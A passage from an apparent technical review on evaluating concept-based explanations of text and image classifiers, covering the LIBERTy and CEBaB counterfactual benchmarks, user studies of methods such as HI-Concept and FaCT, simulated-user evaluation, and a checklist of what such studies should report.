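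The reference effects are approximate. Workers often rewrote much of a review to change one aspect. The labels would show an accidental change in another aspect, but not in tone or length. Each edit is also only one person's version, and another worker might have written one that the classifier rates differently. Even an estimate that matched the true average effect would therefore have some error when compared with these edits.

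### Texts generated from a causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replace the human editor with a structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each. They built three datasets of texts averaging 310 to 350 words:

| Dataset | Text | Prediction | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interviews with nurses | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
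| Disease detection | Forum posts about symptoms | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Personal statements | Three levels of quality | 998 |

In the interviews, for example, a nurse's department depends on gender (0 for female, 1 for male), race (a number from 0 to 3) and random noise:

$$\text{department} = \mathrm{round}(0.5 \cdot \text{gender} + 0.4 \cdot \text{race} + 0.4 + \text{noise}).$$

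For example, a male nurse with race 0 and noise of 0.7 has a sum of 1.6, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. Toker and colleagues create the counterfactual by changing the gender to female and keeping the noise the same. The sum is now 1.1, which rounds to 1, the code for intensive care. GPT-4o writes both interviews from the same template and the same invented personal details, with random sampling turned off.

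The reference effect of gender therefore includes the change of department that follows from it, so it is a total effect. The restaurant edits hold the other aspects fixed, so they give only the direct effect. An explanation that is right about one of these effects can still be wrong about the other.

Toker and colleagues average the three distances from CEBaB into one error score. They add order-faithfulness, which requires an explanation only to rank effects correctly. For example, if more work experience raises the probability of the top CV grade more than a change of age does, the explanation should rank the experience change higher. The score is the share of such comparisons that the explanation gets right, counted separately for each class.

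The table gives averages over five models and three datasets. The matching methods find three existing texts that have the new concept value and are otherwise similar, then use the model's predictions for them.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
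| Matching by sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by a pretrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease data and three models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE is the method here most similar to ablation, because it removes everything in the hidden state from which a linear classifier could detect the concept. On the same data and models, even rewriting had a lower average error (0.59) than LEACE. Removing a concept from the hidden state therefore poorly predicted the effect of changing the text, at least for these symptoms.

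The winning method may owe part of its lead to using a DeBERTa trained on the task, because one of the five explained models is also a DeBERTa trained that way. The method's error was 0.16 for that model. For GPT-4o it was 0.48, only slightly better than the 0.52 of the runner-up in the table.

### Why rewriting did badly

On CEBaB, language models that rewrote the review outperformed matching methods. Toker and colleagues argue that this was partly an artefact, because people and language models both make small edits, so the benchmark favoured rewrites that resembled human ones. LIBERTy derives its reference counterfactuals from the equations of a causal model instead of from human edits.

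However, Gemini was not given those equations, so it could not have inferred that a change of gender would move this nurse to intensive care. Some of its error therefore comes from missing information about an artificial world rather than a poor understanding of the classifier. Toker and colleagues also write that they used the best of four prompts, but in their results a prompt that listed all the concepts had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and better order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54) than the one they used. When GPT-4o screened the CVs, rewriting had the lowest error of all the methods.

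Rewriting a text is still a sensible way to check the effect of changing one thing while the rest stays the same, but it is unsuited to checking total effects unless the rewriter knows what else would change.

### Rankings of concepts and the behaviour of language models

Toker and colleagues also tested whether methods rank concepts correctly over a whole dataset. Guessing would get about half of the comparisons right. ConceptSHAP averaged 0.44 on the interviews, 0.33 on the disease posts and 0.45 on the CVs. The researchers gave it predefined concept directions from TCAV, so the result is only weak evidence about the concepts it discovers by itself.

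A method can do well on average and still make a serious mistake about one concept. For the language model Qwen-2.5 on the interviews, the three most influential concepts were gender, department and age. The best matching method listed gender, seniority and age, so it missed department, the second most influential concept.

The same pairs show how strongly each model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, so the maximum is 2. They report that language models without task-specific training respond less to demographic concepts, and suspect that developers trained them to do so. In CV screening, changing the candidate's age altered GPT-4o's output by 0.36, compared with 0.91 in the equations that generated the data. But in the interviews, changing race altered it by 0.72, more than the 0.48 in the equations and more than in any of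 the other four models.

On the interviews, Llama-3.1's response was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, demographic or not. The model may have been reacting only to new wording, since every counterfactual is a newly written text. A dummy concept, like the one Goyal and colleagues used, would show how much of each effect comes from rewording.

The texts themselves are another source of error. Human annotators could find or infer 94% of the intended concept values on average, but only 85% in the CVs. If a text doesn't express a concept, changing the concept's value may not change anything relevant in the text. The texts are also synthetic, so the ranking of methods may not hold for text written by people.

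### Editing inputs to test a discovered concept

CEBaB and LIBERTy start from named concepts. To use the same kind of test on a discovered concept, someone has to name it first:

1. Name the concept from its highest-scoring inputs, and write down the change in the output that ablation predicts.
2. Ask someone who hasn't seen that prediction to edit the named property in a set of new inputs and leave everything else alone.
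3. Paraphrase the same inputs without changing the property, as a control.
4. Run the unmodified network on all the versions, and record both the output and the concept score.

Suppose ablating the concept named "directing" lowers the probability of a negative rating by 30 percentage points. If deleting complaints about the directing doesn't lower the concept score, the name is probably wrong. If the score falls but the probability changes no more than it does after paraphrasing, ablation probably exaggerated the effect. If the probability changes by much more than 30 points, the network probably also represents the directing somewhere else.

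### Can people predict the network?

An explanation can be accurate but useless to its readers. Zhao and colleagues tested their explanations by showing people 100 news articles from AG-News and asking which topic the classifier would choose. People first answered without help, then saw the same articles with highlighted words and topic keywords. The study included ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept, and Polyjuice, which generates altered sentences to identify which words matter.

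| Help | Correct | Seconds per question | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HI-Concept | 80.5% | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| Polyjuice | 73.5% | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| None | 72.5% | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| ConceptSHAP | 68.5% | 10.6 | 2.7 |

The participants were four volunteer PhD students in AI-related areas. Each answered 50 questions without help and 50 with help. The percentages fit 200 answers per row, but since there were three kinds of help, that would require more answers than this description allows.

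With 200 independent answers per row, HI-Concept's 8-point gain over no help would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The real uncertainty is larger because the answers came from only four people. The order was also fixed, with no help first, ConceptSHAP second and HI-Concept last, so HI-Concept could have benefited from practice and familiarity with the articles. Practice alone can't explain the results, though, because accuracy fell between the first and second rounds.

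Another limit is that people can often predict a good classifier's label by working out the right topic themselves. Articles that the classifier mislabels are more informative. For example, BERT labelled a report on a basketball game between the United States and Spain as "Sports" when the correct label was "World". HI-Concept highlighted "dream team", "game" and the names of countries, which makes the mistake understandable. A study made up largely of such cases would separate participants' knowledge of the classifier from their knowledge of the news.

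### How a copy of the label could win

The volunteers saw the concept explanations while making their predictions, so a concept that copies the predicted class would be ideal in this test. If such a concept is active and its keywords are about sport, a volunteer can correctly answer "Sports" without learning anything about the classifier's reasons. HI-Concept's last-layer concepts tend to match single classes, and GPT-3.5 condensed their keywords into short topic labels for the study. Some of the gain could therefore come from revealing the answer.

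A fairer test would show explanations only while people are learning about the classifier, and then ask about new or altered inputs without any help. Take the classifier that rates a film review negative if it complains about the acting or the directing. After studying some explained reviews, participants see a review with both complaints and have to predict the rating after each of these edits:

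| Edit | Rating |
|---|---|
| Remove the complaint about the acting | Negative |
| Remove the complaint about the directing | Negative |
| Remove both | Positive |
| Remove a remark about the weather | Negative |

Someone who has learned the two reasons can get all four right. A copy of the label gives no basis for choosing between the edits, but a person who has seen only that could still score 75% by answering "negative" every time. About half of the edits in such a study should therefore change the prediction.

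### Ratings of readability

In the user study of FaCT, the image classifier with built-in concepts, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues instead asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable a concept was, from 1 to 5, after seeing the ten images that activated it most. The study covered 200 of FaCT's concepts and 60 channels of the original network. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts as much more interpretable than the channels, in both early and late layers.

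Different groups of people rated each FaCT concept with and without the relevant pixels highlighted. Highlighting raised the average rating of early-layer concepts by about half a point, but the analysis covers only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without it. Concepts chosen for low ratings tend to score higher with new raters even if nothing else changes, and only about four people rated each version, so the gain may be partly a statistical artefact.

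The ratings also give some support to the C²-score, the automatic measure of consistency. Its ranking of late-layer concepts correlated positively with each of the 38 volunteers' ratings, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. These results don't show whether people can predict what the network will do. FaCT's predictions pass through its concepts by design, but a person could recognise every concept, such as a ball or a jersey, and still not know when the network will mistake basketball for volleyball.

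### Simulated users

Studies with people are too slow and expensive for comparing many methods, so *ConSim* (2025) uses large language models instead. The language model receives an explanation and tries to predict the explained model's outputs. This tests the concepts together with how they are communicated, so a good set of concepts with confusing descriptions would get a low score.

Simulated readers can also answer questions about thousands of altered inputs, which makes the fairer test above practical. But they share the weaknesses of human readers and have others. A language model can classify most news articles without any explanation, so only the improvement over that baseline matters. It may also pick up patterns in a long list of keywords that a person would overlook. It would help to include two controls, explanations with the concepts shuffled between inputs and an explanation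 that only copies the label. If either control does as well as the real explanation, the score isn't measuring whether the reader understands the network's reasons. A small group of people should answer some of the same questions to check that the same explanations help them.

### What to report

Other people can judge a concept explanation only if its authors state how they obtained it and what it was up against. A useful report would include:

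- **The network and data:** the layer, the number of inputs, and any that the authors left out, such as those the network got wrong.
- **The training:** the number of concepts, every term in the loss with its weight, the random seeds, and which of the reported measures the training optimised.
- **The rebuilt network:** reconstruction error, recovery accuracy and the KL divergence from the original predictions.
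- **Each concept:** its highest-scoring inputs, who or what named it, how often it is active, and how much of its score's variance lies between predicted classes.
- **Ablation:** the replacement value, the starting hidden state, the measure of change, and both the global and the conditional effect.
- **Changes to the input:** who made them, how many there were, whether related properties could change too, and the effect of a paraphrase or dummy concept.
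- **Baselines:** results for matching with existing inputs, for random directions and for a copy of the label.
- **Prediction by readers:** how many people or which language model took part, their accuracy without help, the order of the conditions, whether they saw the explanation while answering, and how often the network was wrong on the inputs.
- **Failures:** results for each concept, class and dataset, including the concepts whose effects did not survive a change to the input.
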